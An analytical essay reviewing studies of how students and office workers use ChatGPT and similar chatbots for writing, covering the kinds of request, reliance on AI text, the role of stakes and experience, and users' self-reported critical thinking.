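In *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays*, Jelson, Manesh and colleagues (2025) gave 77 college students about half an hour to write an essay on machines replacing people. The question came from the ACT, an American university entrance exam. Students wrote in one browser tab and could switch to a chatbot running GPT-3.5 in another, while the website recorded every keystroke, paste and message. The researchers neither encouraged nor discouraged use of the chatbot.

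The students sent 361 messages, and the researchers sorted 320 of them into four groups:

| Kind of help | Examples | Requests | Students who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Facts, examples, an outline | 79 (25%) | 35 |
| Putting the student's idea into words | Finishing a sentence | 22 (7%) | 10 |
| Reviewing | Proofreading, feedback, cutting | 82 (26%) | 34 |
| Writing whole passages | A conclusion, a full essay | 137 (43%) | 42 |

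They then divided these groups into 26 kinds of request. The most widespread was asking ChatGPT to write the entire essay, which 20 students did, mostly by pasting in the question. Sixteen asked it to proofread.

The students as a group found many uses for ChatGPT, but the 71 who used it averaged only 2.9 of the 26 kinds of use each, calculated from the paper's counts. Of all 77 students, 39 sent at most two messages, including six who sent none. Fifty-five of the 71 users made most of their requests within a single group of uses, and a common pattern was to ask for one passage after another.

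This isn't surprising, because students had only one short essay to write, and a student who gets a usable essay from her first request doesn't need the other 25 kinds. Jelson and colleagues describe the setting as low-stakes and think it captures a common situation, in which students do just enough to produce something "good enough" to submit. That is close to what Simon meant by satisficing. But the experiment had no high-stakes group, so we don't know whether students would have tried more if the essay had mattered.

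The researchers considered the stakes low because nobody would get into trouble for what a teacher might call cheating. Students in a real class might ask for fewer whole essays because they feared getting caught, even if they cared no more about the quality of their work.

### Requests and what students did with the replies

Fifteen students submitted essays that consisted entirely of ChatGPT's text. Some students who relied heavily on the chatbot still put considerable effort into directing it, which Jelson and colleagues call "vibe writing". One sent 11 requests while producing a 641-word essay, 87% of which was ChatGPT's text. This student supplied an argument about which jobs need human intelligence, complained that the conclusion was too whimsical, and told ChatGPT to write more like a science journal. Measured by how much of the essay came from ChatGPT, this student's reliance was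 extreme, but the student tried far more ways of steering the tool than someone who only asked for a proofread.

Other students asked for a lot of text and used little of it. One requested an entire essay, then immediately began typing a different one and pasted in none of the AI's text. Another asked for an introduction and a conclusion, spent 40 to 50 seconds apparently reading them, and wrote new ones. By contrast, seven students asked only for ideas or information but pasted the replies into their essays.

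A log of requests is a poor measure of reliance unless researchers can also see what users did with the replies. Even then, researchers can't tell from keystrokes alone whether a student thought of an argument herself or read it in ChatGPT's reply and retyped it in her own words.

Students who expected ChatGPT to be more useful asked it for whole passages more often, making about a third more of these requests for each extra point on the usefulness scale. Those who found it easier to use made fewer, by about a quarter for each point on the ease-of-use scale. Jelson and colleagues suggest that students who found it easy may have known more precise ways to use it. If so, some people hand over the whole task because they don't know the alternatives.

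This evidence is weak, however. The questionnaire measured how easy students thought ChatGPT was to use, not what they knew it could do. The statistical model also assumes that similar students send similar numbers of requests. When a few students send many, as one did with 27, the model can make a pattern look stronger than it is.

Students with less confidence in their writing sent more requests overall. The extra requests were for help with wording and reviewing, and these students were no more likely than others to ask for whole passages. In the 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues, however, less confident writers valued drafts more highly than confident ones did. Both results could be right, since asking for a draft was free for the students but cost participants in the experiment part of their fee.

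### Students who had lessons in using AI

Students asked for less ready-made text in the Boston University courses that let them use AI for up to half of a paper. Madsen Hardy, Fassihi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use in College Writing Classes*, analysed 44 chat logs from 34 of these students as well as the papers. The logs contained 290 requests:

| Purpose | Share of requests |
|---|---|
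| Revising text | 24.5% |
| Explaining a concept or a source | 23.8% |
| Writing new text | 18.6% |
| Planning | 13.1% |
| Finding sources | 10.7% |
| Feedback | 10.0% |

Students marked 8.2% of the words in the 50 papers as ChatGPT's. Even in the papers with any marked text, the share was only 13.2%.

Higher stakes may explain part of the difference from the study by Jelson and colleagues. But the Boston students had also spent a semester learning to write prompts, check sources and use AI at each stage of a research project. They also had a better version of ChatGPT, and weeks to work instead of half an hour.

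The students also chose whether to share their logs, and only 34 of the 89 in the courses did. Those who had ChatGPT write most of a paper may have been less willing to let their teachers see how. The gap between 43% and 18.6% is also partly due to the two teams classifying requests differently. If a student told ChatGPT to rewrite an essay it had just produced, Jelson and colleagues counted this as writing whole passages, whereas the Boston team's definition of revising covers changes to any existing text.

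### Native speakers and students of English as a foreign language

About a quarter of the Boston students were studying English as a foreign language. Text from ChatGPT made up 5.2% of the words in their papers, compared with 9.8% in native speakers' papers. A larger share of their requests were for revisions (27% compared with 13.1%), and smaller shares were for explanations (4.8% compared with 34.1%) and help finding sources (7.9% compared with 14.2%).

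The order of requests also differed. In the first quarter of a chat, native speakers most often asked for an explanation. The others most often began with planning, moved on to revision, and asked for new text mainly in the last quarter, when those requests made up 30% of their total. A request for a finished paragraph may therefore follow a long discussion in the same chat.

These percentages can't all be right. For revisions to make up 24.5% of all requests, the foreign-language students would have had to send about 82% of all requests, but for explanations to make up 23.8%, they would have had to send about 35%. The gap in requests for explanations is wide enough that its direction is probably correct, but its size is doubtful. The gap also depends on about nine foreign-language students, so one or two with unusual habits could change it a lot. Madsen Hardy and colleagues recommend considerable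 caution about the comparison.

They suggest that the foreign-language students may have been comfortable with other ways of understanding a difficult text, and so used ChatGPT where it helped them most. The students probably knew that ChatGPT could explain an article and chose not to use it that way, since their teachers had demonstrated how it could help with scholarly reading. Someone who saw only the logs might conclude that the students hadn't discovered this use, and most logs come with no information about what users had been shown.

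### Editing, drafting and second attempts

*How People Use ChatGPT*, the 2025 study behind the figures for all ChatGPT messages, found twice as many requests to work on text the user supplied as requests for new text. The larger group includes summarising, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, so the supplied text is not necessarily a draft that the user wrote and wants polished. David Deming, who worked on the study, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that most "writing" use consists of things like summarising documents, critiquing op-eds, cutting 1,000 words to 800 and translating.

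When someone asks ChatGPT to summarize a 30-page report in a paragraph, ChatGPT may write every sentence of the summary, and the report itself may be someone else's work. Counting this as work on the user's own text overstates how often people use ChatGPT to edit their own writing. The two-to-one ratio is a good guide to what people paste in, but not to how much of the writing they do.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages during the study period. Work messages were growing steadily and other messages even faster, so the smaller share does not mean that people were writing less with ChatGPT.

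Those figures leave out chatbots that employers provide. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) covers one of these, Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat. Almost a quarter of its use was for editing text to refine the content, and about a tenth was for general questions. The remaining two-thirds ranged from summarising emails to fixing code.

That range describes the whole workforce, not the typical worker. If 100 employees each used the chatbot for a single, different thing, the company's records would show 100 uses even though nobody had tried a second. The counts also don't separate low-stakes uses from high-stakes ones, since a correction to a lunch invitation and a last edit to a contract both count as editing.

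Whether people ask AI to edit or to draft probably depends largely on what they have when they start. An office worker often has an email or report to improve, while a student with an assigned question has only the question to paste in. The story writers in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* also started without a draft, and just 3% of their requests were about spelling and grammar. Someone who only asks for drafts may simply have tasks that start without any text to edit.

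People differ in how much they rework their requests. In *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025), 36 people, most of whom had written for marketing campaigns, had between one and 18 exchanges with a chatbot. The short conversations were often a single request and a revision. In the longer ones, many writers specified the audience or tone and suggested what to adjust, or asked for several versions and combined the best parts.

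The students in the study by Jelson and colleagues were less persistent. Of the 42 who asked ChatGPT for whole passages, only 12 told it what to change and had it try again. Their feedback was sometimes specific. One student asked for an everyday example like Siri instead of self-driving cars, but another just told ChatGPT to rewrite the essay at college level. Students who asked for ChatGPT's opinion of their essay seldom said whether they cared about its content, organisation or clarity.

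Repeated requests in a log aren't necessarily exploration. Three requests could come from a writer trying different tones, who may learn something she can use later, or from one who types "longer" each time and learns little about the tool.

Researchers can learn more about people's reasons by listening to them while they write. Stuff (2026) describes a small study that did this with college students. The students used AI mostly for ideas, for revision and when they were stuck, and they tended to keep control of the argument and the final phrasing. "I used a lot of AI because I was struggling," one said. In a log, that student might look much like one who didn't want to make the effort. But people who know a researcher is listening may take more care over what they accept.

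### What changes with experience

If people learn by using a tool, their logs should change over time. The largest comparison is in *Learning curves*, a report by Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude. It covers a week in February 2026 and compares people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else.

Longer-standing users were more likely to go back and forth with Claude over a piece of work. They were also 8.7 percentage points less likely to give Claude an instruction and leave the rest to it, according to The Decoder's account of the report. Anthropic had earlier guessed that experienced users would delegate more. Revising manuscripts was among the tasks whose users had used Claude longest, while newer users were more likely to ask for haikus and sports scores.

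Longer-standing users also spread their requests over slightly more kinds of work. The ten most common tasks accounted for 20.7% of their use, compared with 22.2% for newer users. This difference between groups doesn't show that each longer-standing user does a wider range of tasks. If ten newcomers all used Claude for the same three tasks, and ten longer-standing users each used it for one task that nobody else in their group did, the second group's use would be more varied even though each person in it used Claude for fewer tasks.

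The tasks are also too broad to show how people write. They come from a US government list of what workers do in each occupation. An office manager who learnt to paste in an old email so that Claude could match its tone would still be recorded under the same task.

Conversations with longer-term users were about five percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was about three points when the researchers compared people doing the same narrow task, and about four when they also accounted for country, the version of Claude and the type of use. The Decoder concludes that using AI well is a skill that improves with practice. That may be true, but the report compares different people at one point in time instead of following the same people as they gain experience.

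People who sign up early may be more technical to begin with, and those who get poor results may leave. Suppose 100 people join, and half delegate everything while the other half go back and forth with Claude. If 25 of the delegators give up within six months and everyone else stays, the share who go back and forth rises from 50% to 67% without anyone changing how they work. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. Its adjustments for task and country don't remove them, because people with very different abilities can bring the same task to Claude. Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded, but a conversation doesn't show whether, for example, a supplier was annoyed by the email Claude wrote.

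OpenAI has reported that over time people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider variety of tasks, according to FeedBagel's *ChatGPT adoption deepens and widens globally, OpenAI Signals data shows*. But OpenAI's update for the first quarter of 2026 describes "increasingly recurring tasks" and says that users seemed to rely on repeatable uses. These findings are compatible, because people can use ChatGPT for new tasks without changing how they write with it. The manager, for example, may start using it for recipes and holiday plans while still producing every delivery email from one typed line.

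The little evidence on writing itself is less encouraging. In Jo and Raghavan's experiments, people who knew AI writing tools better kept more of the AI's text and did not make more sophisticated requests than others.

Chatbot use changes differently with age than with experience. In Sørhaug's study of Norwegian pupils using school chatbots, as summarised by Anson and Cole, younger pupils mostly asked for information. Requests to produce text or give feedback became more common with age, and made up over half of all requests in grades 11 to 13. Older pupils get longer and harder writing assignments, so the change may reflect their schoolwork more than anything they had learnt about chatbots.

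OpenAI and Anthropic both have an interest in how people read their figures. A report that longer use goes with better results also gives people a reason to subscribe now, and OpenAI said in its summary of the 2025 study that access to AI should be treated as a basic right. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and Anthropic was open about the weaknesses of its own. But the companies choose what to count. They have counted conversations, tasks and successes, but haven't counted how often people would have done better to write two plain lines themselves.

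### Features people never try

There is little direct evidence on unused features. The clearest comes from Grammarly, an older kind of tool that checks and corrects writing. Jelson and colleagues cite two studies in which students often underused what Grammarly could do and made only superficial changes. The students may not have explored the tool, or they may have only wanted to fix typos.

Few of the 77 students asked ChatGPT what it could do. Such questions were so rare that the researchers set them aside with the greetings, thanks and jokes. Some students found a limit by accident when they asked for statistics and the chatbot, which couldn't search the web, declined to give any. The lack of questions fits Carroll and Rosson's paradox of the active user, since people with an essay to finish don't stop to study the software. But it doesn't mean that the students knew little, because some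 may have used ChatGPT for months.

Lessons in using AI might lead students to try a wider range of requests. Madsen Hardy and colleagues describe a study by Usher and Amzalag of students who had not been taught to use AI. These students mostly had the chatbot produce content or find sources, and less often used it to brainstorm or draw ideas together. Usher and Amzalag suspected that people who don't understand how to use a chatbot well keep to basic requests. The wider mix of requests in the Boston courses fits this explanation, but the lessons there weren't randomly assigned, so something else may have caused the difference.

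Sticking to one kind of request can give poor results even when it seems to work. Anson and Cole summarise an experiment in which Janssen and colleagues had ChatGPT improve four letters and emails from organisations. When the researchers asked only for a reader-friendly text, ChatGPT introduced factual errors and inconsistencies. When they specified a reading level, B1, which is intermediate on the European scale for language learners, it made no factual errors and improved readability about as much as professional editors did. The log of someone who always typed the first instruction would look like a successful routine, and she would have no reason to try the second unless she noticed the errors.

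The experiment used only four texts and old versions of ChatGPT, so the particular instruction may no longer matter. But it shows why researchers can't tell from a log with a narrow range of uses whether a user has found what works or stopped looking too soon. To find out, they would have to try other methods on her actual tasks and compare the results. They could also show her a list of the tool's features and ask which ones she already knew.

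Low use of a feature is, by itself, weak evidence that users are overlooking it. *AI in the Enterprise* found that data analysis accounted for 1.5% of requests and image analysis for about 0.5%, but many office workers have few images to analyse. NeuronFeed describes OpenAI's report on a "capability overhang" as being about gaps between what AI tools can do and what people use them for. From a company's point of view, every unused ability is part of that gap, but the only abilities that matter to a manager who writes delivery emails are those that would make the emails better or quicker to write.

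## What users say about stakes, effort and dependence

When researchers ask people why they didn't think hard about an AI tool's output, some say the task was too trivial. These answers support the low-stakes explanation more directly than chat logs can. But users cite trust in the AI more often than low stakes, and they may not be as careful as they say they are.

### Reasons for not thinking hard

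Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three real examples of this use and said whether they had thought critically during the task. Participants said they had in 59% of the 936 examples that remained after the researchers removed vague and duplicate answers.

The researchers also sorted people's comments about what had got in the way of critical thinking:

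| Obstacle | People who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Trusting or relying on the AI | 83 |
| Not being able to improve its output | 72 |
| Not being able to judge its output | 58 |
| The task being trivial | 55 |
| Lack of time | 44 |
| The output being secondary to their goal | 14 |
| Checking not being part of their job | 11 |

The trivial tasks included social media posts and summaries of meeting minutes. By contrast, 116 people said they had thought critically to avoid a bad outcome. One was preparing professional-development records for a pharmacist's review and feared suspension if the records were wrong.

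These figures count only people who brought up a reason themselves, so each reason may have applied to many more. The survey also didn't ask how important each task was, so the researchers couldn't test whether people put less thought into less important tasks. Their evidence on stakes comes only from the comments.

High stakes can also discourage checking when they depend on speed. A sales representative said, "I must reach a certain quota daily or risk losing my job," and so had little time to ponder the AI's output.

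The 72 people who couldn't improve the output are the most relevant to why users may not explore what the tools can do. One had received negative feedback from colleagues on a document, but said, "I'm not sure how I could have improved the text that ChatGPT wrote." Low stakes don't explain her case well, because she had a reason to look for a better method but didn't know what to try.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports similar comments from users of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. One user would not directly use the AI's output if a task was "high-priority or high-value". Another said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless." Some deliberately skipped checks on low-priority work. But people who skipped a check on purpose in one situation could fail to notice poor oversight in another, so the reasons they give can only explain the lapses they know about.

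In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified information from AI, and 51% said it depended on the situation. Many deliberately skipped checks on simple facts or things that didn't affect them. In most cases, though, people seemed to skip checks because they lacked the knowledge to do them.

### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

For each example, Lee and colleagues asked people to rate three kinds of confidence from 1 to 5. They then used a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with each rating while the others stay the same. The outcome here was whether people said they had thought critically:

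| One point more confidence in | Coefficient | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | −0.69 | Halved |
| One's own ability to do it without AI | 0.26 | 30% higher |
| One's ability to evaluate the output | 0.31 | 36% higher |

If someone has a 60% chance of thinking critically about a task, that chance would fall to about 43% with one more point of confidence in the AI, or rise to about 66% with one more point of confidence in their own ability.

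Users' confidence in the AI may partly reflect low stakes, because people tend to trust AI with simple tasks, and simple tasks are often unimportant. One person who asked ChatGPT to make a passage more professional knew it could do this easily, and "just never thought about it". The researchers would have needed ratings of each task's importance and difficulty to tell these explanations apart.

They also asked how much effort various kinds of thinking took compared with working without AI. Where the question applied, people reported less effort for understanding and organising information in 79% of examples, but less effort for evaluation in only 55%. People tended to report less effort on most kinds of thinking, including evaluation, when they were more confident in the AI, and more effort on evaluation and on applying ideas to the task when they were more confident in themselves.

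Less effort doesn't always mean less thought. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused the two, often when they were satisfied with the AI's answer. An office manager who says an email took less effort may have skipped checking it, or she may have checked it and saved only the typing.

The researchers don't claim that confidence caused the differences. The negative coefficient could arise because people who trust the AI stop checking, or because people who check and find mistakes stop trusting it.

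### Small tasks as practice

Lee and colleagues accept that people may not need to think critically about low-stakes tasks. But they worry, following Bainbridge, that people who use their judgement only on important tasks will be out of practice when one comes up. Thinking critically about an email could therefore be worthwhile even if a mistake in it would do no harm.

The survey supports only the first step of this argument, that some people think less about trivial tasks. It didn't measure whether their judgement got worse. The argument also depends on practice carrying over from small tasks to large ones, but noticing a grovelling tone in a delivery email may do little to help someone spot a bad clause in a contract.

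Few participants seemed to see their work this way. Only 13 of the 319 mentioned improving their skills as a reason to think critically. One of them practised by studying each correction ChatGPT made to an important email, rather than by writing without AI, and found that later emails "required less correction". This fits the finding that people learnt to write better cover letters from AI-written examples.

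### Trust and routine use among students

Students who use AI routinely also report thinking less. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities about their coursework in general, not just writing. The survey measured students' trust in AI, their routine use of it and three habits: reflection (noticing gaps in one's own understanding), need for understanding (wanting to know why an answer is right) and critical thinking.

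Trust went with more use, and use went with less of all three habits:

| Link | Strength |
|---|---|
| Trust and routine use | 0.64 |
| Routine use and reflection | −0.66 |
| Routine use and critical thinking | −0.41 |
| Routine use and need for understanding | −0.21 |

The figures are in standard deviations, so a student whose use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to score about two-thirds of a standard deviation below average on reflection. Multiplying the first two figures gives an indirect link of about −0.4 between trust and reflection.

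The exact effect sizes call for some caution. The paper's confidence interval for the −0.21 estimate is 0.09 to 0.34, which may just be missing its minus signs. But its interval for the indirect link between trust and reflection is −0.54 to −0.45, which excludes the paper's own estimate of −0.39.

Experience with AI did not appear to protect students. The links did not differ significantly between the more and less experienced halves of the sample, or between students earlier and later in their degrees. The results don't support the hope that people grow out of uncritical use, though with about 150 students in each half, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

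Students who liked technology, were comfortable with risk and felt confident with computers used AI more and reported less reflection. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that confident people thought more critically, because the two studies measured different kinds of confidence. Lee and colleagues' workers rated their ability to do a particular task without AI, while the students rated their ability with computers, and someone who is very good with software can still doubt their own writing.

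Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a "cognitive debt cycle", in which using AI weakens students' habits of thought and weaker habits lead to more use. A single survey can't show this, because the results would look the same if students who never enjoyed reflecting were more attracted to AI. Surveying the same students several times would be a better test, because it could show whether heavy use comes before or after a decline in reflection.

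### Why dependent writers scored highest

Two 2026 papers sort student writers by how they rely on AI. In one, dependent writers, who hand over nearly everything to AI, surprisingly gave some of the highest ratings for their engagement and writing, while strategic writers, who use AI for a set purpose and evaluate what it returns, gave the lowest.

Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, surveyed 382 students at an American university and assigned each to the type on which they scored highest. These are some of the average ratings, from 1 to 7:

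| Rating | Strategic (131 students) | Instrumental (118) | Dialogic (116) | Dependent (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 2.32 | 4.62 | 4.11 | 4.82 |
| Drafting | 2.11 | 4.31 | 4.11 | 4.47 |
| Quality | 2.37 | 4.97 | 4.73 | 5.24 |
| Clarity | 2.47 | 4.91 | 4.47 | 4.62 |
| Originality | 1.85 | 3.99 | 3.21 | 4.35 |
| Critical thinking | 2.28 | 4.44 | 3.73 | 4.18 |

The wording of the questions explains most of this. Each statement began "I use generative AI tools to", so students were rating what they used AI for, not how well they wrote. A student who comes up with original arguments herself should strongly disagree that she uses AI to be original, and will score 1 for originality. Hossain recognises this and gives the example of an engineering student whose originality score was close to the minimum, although he approached AI output by "trying to disprove it almost".

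Hossain writes that dependent writers scored highest on every measure, but instrumental writers, who use AI for surface-level tasks, scored higher on clarity and critical thinking. There were only 17 dependent writers, so the order of the top three groups is uncertain. The wide gap between strategic writers and everyone else is much more reliable.

That gap doesn't show that strategic students write better, either. Hossain calls them the most sophisticated group, but nobody marked their work.

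The strategic group probably also includes people who avoid AI altogether. In written comments, 47 students said they refused to use it on principle, and Hossain reports that their scores resembled those of light strategic users. If all 47 were in the strategic group, they made up more than a third of it. One statement used to identify strategic writers was about avoiding AI unless it suited their objectives, and someone who never uses AI could agree with that.

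The second paper, by Hossain and Nawmi, tests the questionnaire on the same 382 students, so it isn't independent confirmation. The four types fitted the answers poorly, but the fit improved when the researchers split strategic reliance into planning how to use AI and evaluating its output. Students said they did much more evaluating (5.11 out of 7) than planning (3.54).

The papers also differ on how students were classified. Hossain reports that every student scored at least 5 on their main type, while Hossain and Nawmi say they applied no minimum. Students who reject AI and score low on every type could not have met a minimum of 5. Without a minimum, a student could be classified as dependent while disagreeing with most statements about dependence.

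Students who said they evaluated AI text more were only slightly less likely to report dependent habits, such as accepting AI text by default (the correlation was −0.09). Hossain and Nawmi take this as evidence that the questionnaire measures two distinct things, evaluation and dependence. It may also mean that the same students check the AI's text in some assignments and accept it in others, as the low-stakes explanation predicts. To find out, researchers would have to ask about important and unimportant writing separately.

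Hossain also found that students who rated their knowledge of AI higher were much less likely to be dependent than strategic, while those with more experience using it were more likely to be dependent. The knowledge score relied on statements such as "I can detect errors and bias in AI-generated content", which is close to the checking that defines strategic writers. Some of the apparent benefit of knowledge may therefore come from overlap between the two measures.

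### When effort feels pointless

People may also stop making an effort because AI could do the work, even when the work matters to them. The best interviews on this are about programming rather than writing. For *Why Put in This Much Effort?*, Tran, Harper and Price (2026) interviewed 13 engineering students taking an introductory course in MATLAB, a programming language.

One student who found coding exciting said it was "kind of demoralizing" that AI could do in three seconds what took her so long. Another asked why anyone would spend an hour on an assignment that ChatGPT could finish in ten minutes. Some objected to other students' use of AI. One complained that people who used it could get higher grades for less work, and asked, "why put in this much effort?"

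Twelve of the 13 participants valued learning through effort but still felt drawn to AI. Seven of them limited their use, for instance by turning to AI only after their best attempt at a problem. The other five used it in ways they thought conflicted with their values. Tran and colleagues suggest that the seven had better strategies, not stronger values. But several of the seven had programmed before and may have needed less help.

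The students' assignments counted towards their grades, so this is different from not caring about the result. If the AI's version is as good as a student's own, raising the stakes gives her no extra reason to do the work herself. She would still have a reason to check the AI's version, and to learn the skill if she will need it without AI.

The same may happen with writing. If a supplier will move a delivery however the email is worded, a manager gains little by writing it herself. People probably feel this less with a personal letter, where the reader may care who wrote it. We can't tell from the interviews, and even in programming the feeling may be weaker than they suggest. Before asking about motivation, the researchers showed everyone a short video of AI writing code, which may have made participants more aware of its speed.

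### What people forget, hide or can't judge

Surveys probably miss many of the least important tasks. Lee and colleagues asked each person for three examples, and someone who skims ten AI-written emails a day may remember none of them. The survey also began with examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of a generated email, so that people would recognise it in their own work. This may also have led some to report checks they hadn't made.

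*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people also overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. The researchers had one group predict how much time and effort the tasks would take with and without AI, and measured both in another group that did the tasks. Users may therefore be sincere when they say they rely on AI because it saves effort, but this may not be a good reason if it saves less than they think.

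Hossain's interviewees tended to describe dependence as something they used to do or something other students did. Some had probably changed; one described realising that her grades were rising but she "wasn't actually learning anything". But many people want to look careful, especially when talking to researchers at their own university, and those who are still dependent may find it easier to talk about the past. The count of 17 dependent writers is therefore probably too low.

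Questionnaires can also fail to distinguish frequent use from dependence. Hossain measured the intensity of students' reliance by averaging all 20 statements about how they used AI, including four about evaluating its output. If a student raised her answers on those four from 2 to 7, her intensity score would rise by one point, although she had only become more careful. Intensity strongly predicted how much students said AI helped their writing, but this is almost circular because both scores rise with the use of AI.

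Someone who uses AI every day to fix her spelling may be less dependent than someone who uses it twice a month and can't write a difficult letter without it. To compare their dependence, researchers would need to see what each can write alone.

### How the reports compare with the incentive experiments

In surveys, users say they accept AI output more readily when it is unimportant. Consistent with this, participants in experiments who were paid for good answers generally followed less of the AI's wrong advice.

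Users say they can choose to check important work when they need to. But Shaw and Nave's participants still accepted more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers when they were paid for accuracy and told after each puzzle whether they were right. The payments were small compared with what someone would lose by losing a job, so people may check more thoroughly at work. However, users may also count a quick read as a check, and the surveys didn't measure whether their checks found errors.

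The obstacles people described to Lee and colleagues help explain why money has a limited effect. A bonus gives people a reason to check an answer, but not the knowledge to judge it or ideas for improving it. In Johnson's small experiment with made-up X-rays, higher stakes made people slower but no more accurate.

Users' accounts of hurrying fit the experiments less well. People say they check less when rushed, but a 30-second limit did not make Shaw and Nave's participants noticeably worse at rejecting wrong answers. Even without a limit, they followed about three-quarters of the wrong answers, so they may have been checking too little for a limit to make much difference. Time pressure at work also differs from the experiment's because it lasts longer and people have other tasks to do.

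A study could compare users' reports with their behaviour by giving people AI drafts with planted errors, telling some of them that the text was important, and later asking everyone how carefully they had checked. If those told it was important reported much more care but found few more errors than the others, their reports would reflect how carefully they meant to check more than how carefully they did.
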